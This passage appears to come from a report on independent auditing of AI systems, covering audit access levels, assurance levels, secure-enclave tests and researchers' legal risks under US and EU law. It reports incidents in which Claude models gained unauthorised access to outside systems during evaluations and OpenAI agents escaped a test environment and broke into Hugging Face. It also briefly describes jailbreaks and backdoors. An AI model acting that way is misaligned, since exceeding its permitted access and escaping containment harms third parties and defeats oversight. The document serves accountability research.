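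Some recent reports are more open about this. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they relied solely on the company's internal version of the document. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed it. These disclosures show that they checked the company's reasoning but not the underlying tests.

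A reviewer needs a test's settings to rerun it, but developers rarely publish all of them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the temperature. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Different settings could explain much of this without anyone being dishonest, but a reader who saw only one of the scores would not know that they disagreed.

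Even a perfect rerun uses the developer's own scenarios. A reviewer who doubts them can write new ones, perhaps with a different kind of web page or a less helpful request. Suppose the agent then picks protected photographs in 12 of 300 runs. The developer may object that the new scenarios are unrealistic, and the travel company would have to decide which set is more like its own work. But it would know that the clean record doesn't extend to every ordinary request. Testing with new scenarios is probably the most useful check of conduct compliance, because an outsider can do it with a customer account and the developer can't train the agent on scenarios the developer hasn't seen.

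Only records can show what the developer tested and what it left out, but a company may not know what its own records contain. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff identified the set in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

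In this case, preparing records for an outsider helped expose the gap. An outsider who received only the original 141,000 transcripts would have had no obvious way to notice that some were missing. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, which they do not think is feasible yet.

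## What access do outside evaluators need?

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to shortlist job applicants, and a researcher suspects that it favours men. The researcher can submit a few thousand invented applications under men's and women's names and compare the results, using only the employer's application form. But the developer of the underlying model may also have a legal duty to follow its own safety framework, and the researcher can't learn from these applications whether the developer ran the tests the framework lists.

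### What each kind of access can answer

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and computations and fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. "Outside-the-box" access covers records of how the company built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data and internal test results.

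| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the system shortlist men more often than equally qualified women? | Did the developer run every test in its safety framework? |
| White-box | Does the model still know how to commit a crime that it refuses to explain? | Did the developer obtain its training data lawfully? |
| Documentary | Did the person named in the safety framework approve the release? | How does the system treat applicants unlike any in the developer's tests? |

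The difference in shortlisting is easy to calculate:

gap = | share of men shortlisted − share of women shortlisted |

If the system shortlists about 30% of applicants, the margin of error for the gap between two groups' shortlisting rates is about 13 percentage points with 100 applications from each group, and about 3 with 2,000 from each. A gap gives a regulator a reason to ask the employer for a justification, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may have a lawful one.

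White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect examples of how the chatbot answers conservatives and liberals. If no classifier could tell the two groups apart from the model's internal activity, the auditor would have more reason to think the chatbot treats them alike. A similar check could test whether the shortlisting model's internal activity reveals an applicant's sex, though a better classifier might find a signal that the auditor's classifier missed.

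Evaluators use "grey-box" for anything between black-box and white-box access, but disagree on what it includes. For Casper and colleagues, it means a partial view of the model's internals, without fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes fine-tuning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the term covers logs and system prompts but none of the model's internals. A reader therefore learns little from an audit report that describes the auditors' access only as grey-box.

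### The files a legal question depends on

An evaluator who wants to explain a breach, or decide who is responsible for it, will usually need documents:

- The behaviour specification is the developer's written account of how the model should act. It may state what the model should do when a user's instruction conflicts with the law.
- The system prompt has to be the version in force when the breach happened, because a company can rewrite it in minutes.
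- Records of legal design choices show, for example, which laws the developer considered and who labelled its examples of lawful and unlawful conduct.
- Training data records show what the developer copied. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors may need the data itself to assess compliance with copyright law.
- Usage logs, including records of the tools an agent used, show what the system did for real customers.
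- Incident files, such as complaints and internal reports, help to establish what the company knew and when. This matters for any rule that depends on knowledge or negligence.

Kolt and colleagues propose a right of access to the specification, system prompt and legal design choices, as they apply to the model in actual use.

Different companies may hold different parts of this. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the developer typically has the model and its training data, while a business that deploys the model has the logs, system prompts and records of tool use. A regulator who arrives after an incident typically has none of these and depends on both companies to cooperate. If the shortlisting system rejected women because of an instruction from the employer, the developer's files might contain no record of that instruction.

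### The case against black-box audits

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and their paper was the first to argue the opposite in full.

An AI model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones matter, and will probably miss a rare failure such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. With white-box access, a program can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and so search for failures more efficiently. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running such a search on an open model and trying the results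 on the closed ones.

Black-box testing also doesn't show which part of a system produced a result. A chatbot may refuse an unlawful request because of its training or because a separate filter blocked it, and a deployer who uses the model without the filter needs to know which. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, since language models' explanations often don't match their actual reasoning.

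Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had and get deeper access when the stakes call for more scrutiny. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the system. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access.

The argument applies best to claims that a system is safe or lawful. It matters less for proving that breaches happen, since the tests of AI agents described earlier revealed many without access to a model's internals. Much of the paper's evidence also concerns deliberate attacks, but many legal breaches happen in response to ordinary requests.

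Since 2024, a few evaluators have got more than black-box access, including some who now work inside companies. Researchers have also begun to measure what more access is worth. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model they could see, how many queries they could make and how large the networks were. They gave them three tasks:

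- To estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, the auditors benefited more from extra queries and computing power than from access to the model's internals.
- To detect a developer that had swapped the model's real response for its response to another input, access to the internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, the auditors needed some access to the internals, but seeing further layers added little. On kinds of lie they had not met in training, more access did not always help.

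The fairness result supports the researcher with the invented job applications, at least in principle. Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers trained on synthetic data for that task, so the result may not apply to a commercial hiring system. They also suggest that companies and auditors could trade one resource for another, such as more queries instead of access to the model's internals. This seems reasonable for measuring behaviour. But the experiments did not include documents, and more computing power cannot replace a missing record of who approved a release.

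### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as requiring "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a study that uses only a customer account would not count, regardless of its quality. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and judges the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, including the law. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

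Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, decision records, incident information and staff interviews, for months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
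| AAL-3, high | Every model, process and decision, for years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, with hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has found an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit can find an obvious contradiction between a developer's policies and its documents, but it can't show whether staff do what the documents say. Checking whether a developer followed its safety framework therefore requires at least AAL-2. An AAL-2 auditor reads release checklists and decision records, asks staff how they make decisions in practice, and repeats some of the developer's tests. The auditor could discover that the developer published only its favourable results, but would miss a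 breach in a system outside the sample.

An AAL-3 auditor can examine anything and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat. Its methods include taking apart samples of computer hardware to look for tampering and paying whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026, and the two higher levels perhaps during 2027 if investment began soon. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose.

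The levels also measure confidence in an audit's findings, not how much of the law it covers. The proposed audits focus on misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A company could pass at AAL-4 and still infringe copyright if copyright was outside the audit's scope. Developers also run many versions of their models, some for internal use and some customised for particular clients, so a clean report on the best-known version may be accurate but give a misleading picture of the company.

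When Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice in December 2025, evaluators had much less access than these proposals call for. Most had the same access as any customer. METR, Apollo Research and the American and British government institutes had more in pilots, where they could, for example, read a model's written reasoning, but evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. They seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Companies also changed models during evaluations, set very low query limits and often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions.

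Brundage and colleagues want an auditor to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. That would give companies an incentive to cooperate if they need the auditor's approval for something.

### Trade secrets, personal data and stolen models

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. A competitor could learn a lot from a developer's training methods, and a thief with a copy of the model could run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some material, and that an auditor who works for several developers might pass one developer's ideas to another. Training data and usage logs can also contain personal information about people who never agreed to let an auditor read it.

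Trade secrets are a weaker reason to limit auditors' access than they seem, because thousands of employees already know some of them. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to recruit employees. Confidentiality agreements can bind both groups. Personal data is a harder problem, because a contract between the company and its auditor doesn't give customers any say in who sees their data in the logs. Removing names or letting the auditor see only a sample would reduce the intrusion, but could hide the pattern the auditor is looking for.

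One solution is for the auditor to work at the company's offices, perhaps on a monitored computer, and take no files away. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site review suits documents and interviews, but it's expensive and gives the company considerable control over what the auditor sees. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, theirs was the only external investigation. It was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers could not query the main model involved.

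A restricted research interface lets an auditor test a model's internals remotely while the model stays on the developer's servers. In one version, the auditor writes the tests using a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. Casper and colleagues accept that such interfaces are hard to design, because an auditor who sees enough of the internal calculations may be able to reconstruct the model. They also suggest a procedure for resolving disputes over particular requests.

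Evaluators have secrets too, since a developer can read any test questions they send through its ordinary interface. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, use a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its owner can't read it. The test has four steps:

1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on.
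2. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions, both in encrypted form.
3. The enclave runs the test.
4. The evaluator receives overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

An early trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British institute, used five rows of data and GPT-2, a small, long-outdated model. The new pilot ran private safety questions on a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%.

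The two sides still have to trust that the agreed software has no exploitable flaw and that the chip maker and the cloud provider don't collude. In the pilot, Google ran the cloud service and also owned the model, so the evaluators' protection depended heavily on the chip makers. The fingerprint covers the software but not the choice of model, so evaluators would need another way to confirm that customers get the model that was tested. Overall scores are also not much use to a lawyer who needs to read the model's answers, unless both sides agree to release those answers. Enclaves are promising for standard tests of behaviour, but they can't replace interviews or a search of the company's files.

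### Money, computers and time

Outside evaluators need the resources to do the work as well as permission to do it. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that academic laboratories produced about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. In papers at a leading conference in 2021, teams with industry members reported using hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams. Besiroglu and colleagues expect academics to scrutinise the largest models less as a result, and recommend publicly funded computing and structured access to companies' systems.

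These figures mostly describe the cost of building models, and testing one costs far less. But a shortage of computing power also affects which models academics study. By 2021, about 3% of papers at the same conference used or examined BERT, a language model that Google had released for anyone to download. Researchers limited to free models may learn little about the models most people use.

Legal evaluations also require someone to pay lawyers qualified in the relevant country to define a breach and review the results. An audit takes up the company's staff time too, because engineers must explain the records and managers must sit for interviews. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model can require settings that took its developer weeks or months to find, so an hour with the right engineer might save an auditor a great deal of work.

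### Which countries can run their own tests?

In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by an international network of government institutes, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on its own platform and wrote the scoring guides. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, use this case to distinguish taking part in an evaluation from having control over it. Their PAAI framework asks about four things:

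- Power: who decides what to test, and who controls the computers, data, funding and model access?
- Access: on what terms can the evaluators use these resources, and for how long?
- Adequacy: is the evaluation rigorous, and does it fit the place where people will use the system?
- Independence: can the evaluators choose their targets, run and repeat the tests, and publish without anyone's approval?

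Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. In four, people or institutions outside Africa controlled the resources and most or all of the design. In five, African teams led the design but did not control the resources needed to run or continue the work. In the other three, African teams had at least partial control of both design and resources. Only two of these, Sunbird AI in Uganda and the South African SAfriSenti project, reached a high level of independence.

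Neither Sunbird nor SAfriSenti needed a data centre. Sunbird used about 20 hours on powerful processors, paid for by a grant, and SAfriSenti used university computers and paid cloud services with no outside funding. In a Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries, the analysis ran on a single consumer graphics card. The African hospitals that supplied the scans had no documented role in the study's design or analysis, and the cost of hardware can't explain their absence.

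The ten institutes in the network's three joint tests divided the work in a similar way. Singapore and the United Kingdom ran models in all three tests, Australia in two, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office in one each. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. National income doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Canada is rich, and either institute may have chosen its role. In the 2025 test, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan institute was well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring.

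These findings come from public documents, which may leave out some of the participants' work. Adan and colleagues also count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so it's unsurprising that teams with their own resources score higher. They treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, but a technology company's free credits as at most partly the evaluator's own, because the company can withdraw them. This distinction is fair, although grants also end.

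None of the twelve projects aimed to test legal compliance, but the problem may be worse for legal compliance because each country has its own laws. Testing whether an agent obeys Kenyan consumer law requires Kenyan lawyers and someone willing to repeat the test when the model or the law changes. A foreign institute or a developer may not consider that a priority.

Free credits from developers and cloud companies help, but none of the programmes that the African projects used offered long-term access without requiring researchers to reapply. None of the commercial programmes published its rules on what researchers may publish, so a researcher who expects to find violations can't tell from the public terms whether reporting them would put the next grant of credits at risk.

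## What legal risks do researchers run when they test without permission?

A researcher who sends fake job applications to an AI hiring system is probably breaking the website's terms of use, which usually require applicants to give true information. Asking permission would spoil the test, because the employer could refuse or watch for the fake names. A lot of outside testing of AI systems is done through an ordinary account without the company's agreement.

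Researchers who test without permission are most likely to lose their accounts. In the United States, court rulings and a Justice Department policy have made criminal charges unlikely. Companies rarely sue, but a lawsuit can take years even when the company loses.

### Losing the account

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers.

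In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. The company banned him twice after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too, without refunding his subscriptions. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban for anyone who used the service to "try to violate" intellectual property rights. That wording could easily cover someone testing whether the generator infringes copyright.

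A ban can also stop a researcher's other work on the same system. Longpre and coauthors describe researchers choosing safer topics as a result, or sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who was deterred from starting. They compared seven companies' policies in early 2024 and found an appeals process at only three.

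Researchers can avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model, which is one reason so many studied Meta's Llama models. But they can't download a hiring system that an employer runs on its own website.

### Is it a crime to break a website's terms?

A company can sue for damages if a researcher breaches its terms, but a few thousand fake job applications cost an employer little, so its claim would normally be small.

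The greater fear was prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers people who access a computer without authorisation and people who exceed the access they were given. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding access, the researcher who submitted invented applications could have committed a crime.

*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) concerned almost the same test. Academics planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to look for discrimination, and they challenged the CFAA in a federal court in Washington, D.C. The judge held that merely violating a public website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. He then dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow his ruling.

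The Supreme Court narrowed the Act's reach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database, which his department's rules prohibited. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

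Researchers face more legal risk once a company has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter that withdrew its permission. Opening a new account after a ban may therefore be riskier than anything the researcher did with the old one.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. A source quoted by CyberScoop said the policy also "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that existing protections cover the search for security flaws. Researchers also test AI systems for problems such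 as discrimination and copyright infringement, which may not count as security research. Someone testing whether a system's conduct complies with the law could therefore have less protection than someone looking for security flaws.

### The Copyright Office's decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions. In October 2024 it rejected one for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

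Researchers gained something from the refusal, because the main reason for it was that section 1201 probably does not apply to their work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considers three barriers that AI companies put up:

- Account checks are real locks, and hacking into a login system could break the law. But a researcher who registers again after a ban is using valid credentials, which most district courts do not treat as bypassing a lock.
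- Rate limits restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. A program that waits before trying again is mostly complying with the limit.
- Guardrails are the filters and training that make a model refuse some requests. A huge variety of prompts gets through them, and the system does not appear to process a "jailbreak" prompt, one written to get around a refusal, any differently from others.

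On this view, researchers do not breach section 1201 when they reword a prompt until a model continues a copyrighted novel, as Ahmed and colleagues did. They may still breach the company's terms, and the Copyright Office says that it is not approving such conduct.

Its reading is not an exemption, and a court could disagree. The NTIA, which advises on these decisions, already disagrees on one point, as it thinks that using a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt would count as bypassing a lock. This matters for testing legal compliance because the system prompt may contain the instruction that caused a breach.

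The petition also failed for lack of evidence. Its supporters said that section 1201 deterred research, but they gave no example of a project abandoned because of it. The Copyright Office cited Longpre and colleagues' paper against them, since Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that legal protection alone doesn't prevent account suspensions. The Office concluded that the real obstacle was companies' control over their own closed systems. An official later said the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

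Petitions for new exemptions in the next round were due by 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October, the Office published a notice grouping the proposals into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December, and opponents by 22 February 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. To get a different result from 2024, supporters of an exemption for AI research will need examples of work that section 1201 itself prevented.

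### Personal data and the NYU Ad Observatory

Data protection law applies to researchers as well as to the companies they test. If a chatbot reveals somebody's address during a test and a European university stores the transcript, the university generally becomes responsible for that personal data under the GDPR. The regulation gives scientific researchers some leeway, for example on how long they can keep data, but the university still needs a legal basis for holding the data and has to protect it. Testing with invented applicants rather than logs of real conversations largely avoids this problem.

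A company can also cite other people's privacy as a reason to stop research. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political ads on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and information about why Facebook had shown them. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the project stop collecting data. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its ad library and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts.

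Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy in line with its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied in a public letter that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, but the letter did not oblige Facebook to restore the accounts. Facebook's privacy concern had some basis, since a browser extension can collect data about people who never agreed to take part. But the company was judging a project that examined its own conduct, and it could enforce its view without going to court.

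### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit campaign group, published studies reporting that antisemitic and anti-Muslim hate speech had increased on Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in late 2022. X sued CCDH in 2023. Its claims included breach of contract and violation of the CFAA, according to Nayar's post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. X's terms prohibit scraping. X argued that CCDH's research had driven away advertisers and cost it millions of dollars, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*.

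The court dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024. According to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*, Judge Charles Breyer wrote that the case was clearly about speech, although X described it as being about contract and unlawful scraping. Gurakar, also writing for EFF, reads the ruling as confirming a right to criticise platforms without fear of retaliatory lawsuits. EFF and the Knight Institute both filed briefs supporting CCDH, so they are not neutral about what the ruling means.

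The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard X's appeal on 30 September 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of X's arguments, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the company's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The Knight Institute's case page lists the decision as pending.

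The damages question matters beyond social media. If a company can recover the business it loses when an accurate report drives customers away, a small breach of its terms could cost a researcher millions. If it can recover only the direct cost of the scraping, most such suits would be worth bringing only to punish the defendant. CCDH won its case in 2024, but X's appeal has kept the dispute going more than three years after the company sued. Few individual researchers could pay lawyers for that long, though a university might.

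### The visa measures of December 2025

On 23 December 2025, the US State Department announced visa restrictions on CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans, all of whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. The others were the former European commissioner Thierry Breton, the head of the Global Disinformation Index, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse.

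Ahmed, a British citizen living in the United States, sued to prevent his detention and deportation. Judge Loretta Preska in New York dismissed the case on 8 September 2026 (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear his constitutional claims. She left an earlier restraining order in place for the time being. CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026) describes the threatened deportation as a response to his work on online safety.

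The five are campaigners and a former official, not academics who test AI systems. But many AI researchers at American universities are foreign citizens, and they may now hesitate to work on a subject that the government regards as censorship. A technology company's safe harbour would not protect them from government action.

### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue over good-faith research that follows a published disclosure policy. The policy might require researchers to protect users' privacy and give the company time to fix a problem before they publish it. Under a technical safe harbour, the company agrees not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, or at least to give them a fair way to get their accounts back.

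| Risk to the researcher | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| The company sues over its terms or under the CFAA | Protects | No help |
| The company closes the account | No help | Protects, or allows a quick appeal |
| A prosecutor brings charges | Indirect help, because the company allowed the access | Little help |
| Someone else sues, such as a person whose data leaked | No help, unless the company agrees to support the researcher | No help |

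A company's promise cannot make it legal to generate illegal material, such as certain images. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments give clear guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, create a statutory safe harbour.

A safe harbour promise is also weak if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over this decision. Most safe harbours at the time covered only traditional security research. OpenAI extended its own to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the wording somewhat ambiguous.

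The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, protects some independent evaluators. Companies that sign agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators to whom they give access under the code, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as following a disclosure procedure. The protection covers only testing for the most serious risks, so it may not cover an academic who studies copyright or job discrimination through an ordinary account.

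HackerOne (2026), a company that organises security testing for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. According to CyberScoop, they promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if third parties bring claims over authorised work. The promise covers only authorised research, so researchers should check which systems a company has included. HackerOne sells testing services and benefits when more companies invite testers.

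The main American protections described here are still company promises, court rulings and a Justice Department policy, none of which is a statute written for AI research. American researchers have looked to Congress for firmer protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) notes that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

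### Would safe harbours protect bad actors?

Companies have good reason to ban attempts to get around their safeguards. Someone who asks a model a hundred times for help with fraud may well be a fraudster, and fraudsters would claim to be researchers if that kept their accounts open.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on people's conduct, judged afterwards, rather than on who they are. Anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules would lose the protection. HackerOne's *Safe harbor* similarly excludes research for extortion, and uses common practice in security research to resolve disputes about good faith. Longpre and colleagues add that the existing rules deter honest testers more than criminals, who don't mind breaking the terms.

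The legal safe harbour is defensible because a promise not to sue is of little use to a fraudster, who would have to justify the conduct in court to benefit from it. The technical safe harbour is harder to defend, because a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do with the answers. Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty. They suggest that companies either let trusted universities or non-profits vouch for researchers or review suspensions quickly.

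Vouching favours people with good connections, a problem the paper also criticises in existing access programmes, and an appeal may come too late for a study that needs the same version of a model throughout. But many tests of conduct compliance need no exemption from safeguards. Asking a model to choose a photograph or sort job applications is an ordinary request, and the researcher mainly needs the company not to close the account after an embarrassing result.

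### Where to send the report

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software can follow an established routine: tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix, then publish. AI researchers have no such routine. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop that October, reports that Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described his own disclosure process as ad hoc. He said it was unclear whom to notify when a flaw in a developer's model also affects every company that builds on it.

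Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a framework for coordinated flaw disclosure at the same workshop. Developers would publish more detail about what each model is for. The framework would also provide automated checks of reported flaws and a procedure for settling disputes over whether something is a flaw, and its scope would change as people found new uses for AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass each report to every company it affects.

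Legal flaws fit this model less well than security flaws. A developer will normally accept that a leaked password is a problem, but it may deny that a gap in shortlisting rates between men and women is unlawful. The employer may also have set the criteria that produced the gap. A report also puts the company on notice. Where liability depends on what the company knew, a dated report could later be evidence against it, which makes it useful to regulators and perhaps unwelcome to the company. The researcher may need to send the report to the developer, the employer and a regulator.

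### Europe's right to platform data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some company data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as very large.

To get internal data, researchers must belong to a research organisation, such as a university, and be independent of commercial interests. They must disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, explain why they need it, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The project must study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, or what the platform does about them. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply as follows:

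1. They submit a request through an online portal. The regulator in the platform's home country, which for many large platforms is Ireland, decides whether they qualify.
2. If they do, that regulator sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets.
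4. The regulator rules on any such objection, and the platform then gives the researchers access.

A separate rule covers public data, such as posts anyone can read. Both academics and researchers at non-profit groups can use this rule without a regulator approving them first, though they must meet most of the same conditions.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision finding that a company had breached the DSA. One of the three breaches was restricting researchers' access to public data. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the data independently, including by scraping, and X unnecessarily obstructed those who asked for access. X's suit against CCDH in California rests on a similar ban. A company can therefore be fined in one jurisdiction partly for the kind of term it tries to enforce against researchers in another.

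The right is much narrower for AI systems. Article 40 does not cover a language model sold through a developer interface. A chatbot built into a designated platform, such as Grok on X, can come under the DSA as part of that platform. A stand-alone chatbot needs its own designation, perhaps as a search engine if it searches the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation, and the European Commission was considering designating it late that year. An employer's hiring system has far too few users to qualify, so the researcher with the invented applications would still have to test it through the public application form.

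## What may evaluators working inside a company publish?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider to whom a company gives access similar to an employee's. The evaluator can read internal documents and talk to staff, and in return agrees to keep some of what they learn confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026, with rather different rules on what evaluators may tell the public.

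Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test a finished model shortly before release arrive too late. The problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo Research has a stake in this conclusion, but the argument also applies to developer compliance.

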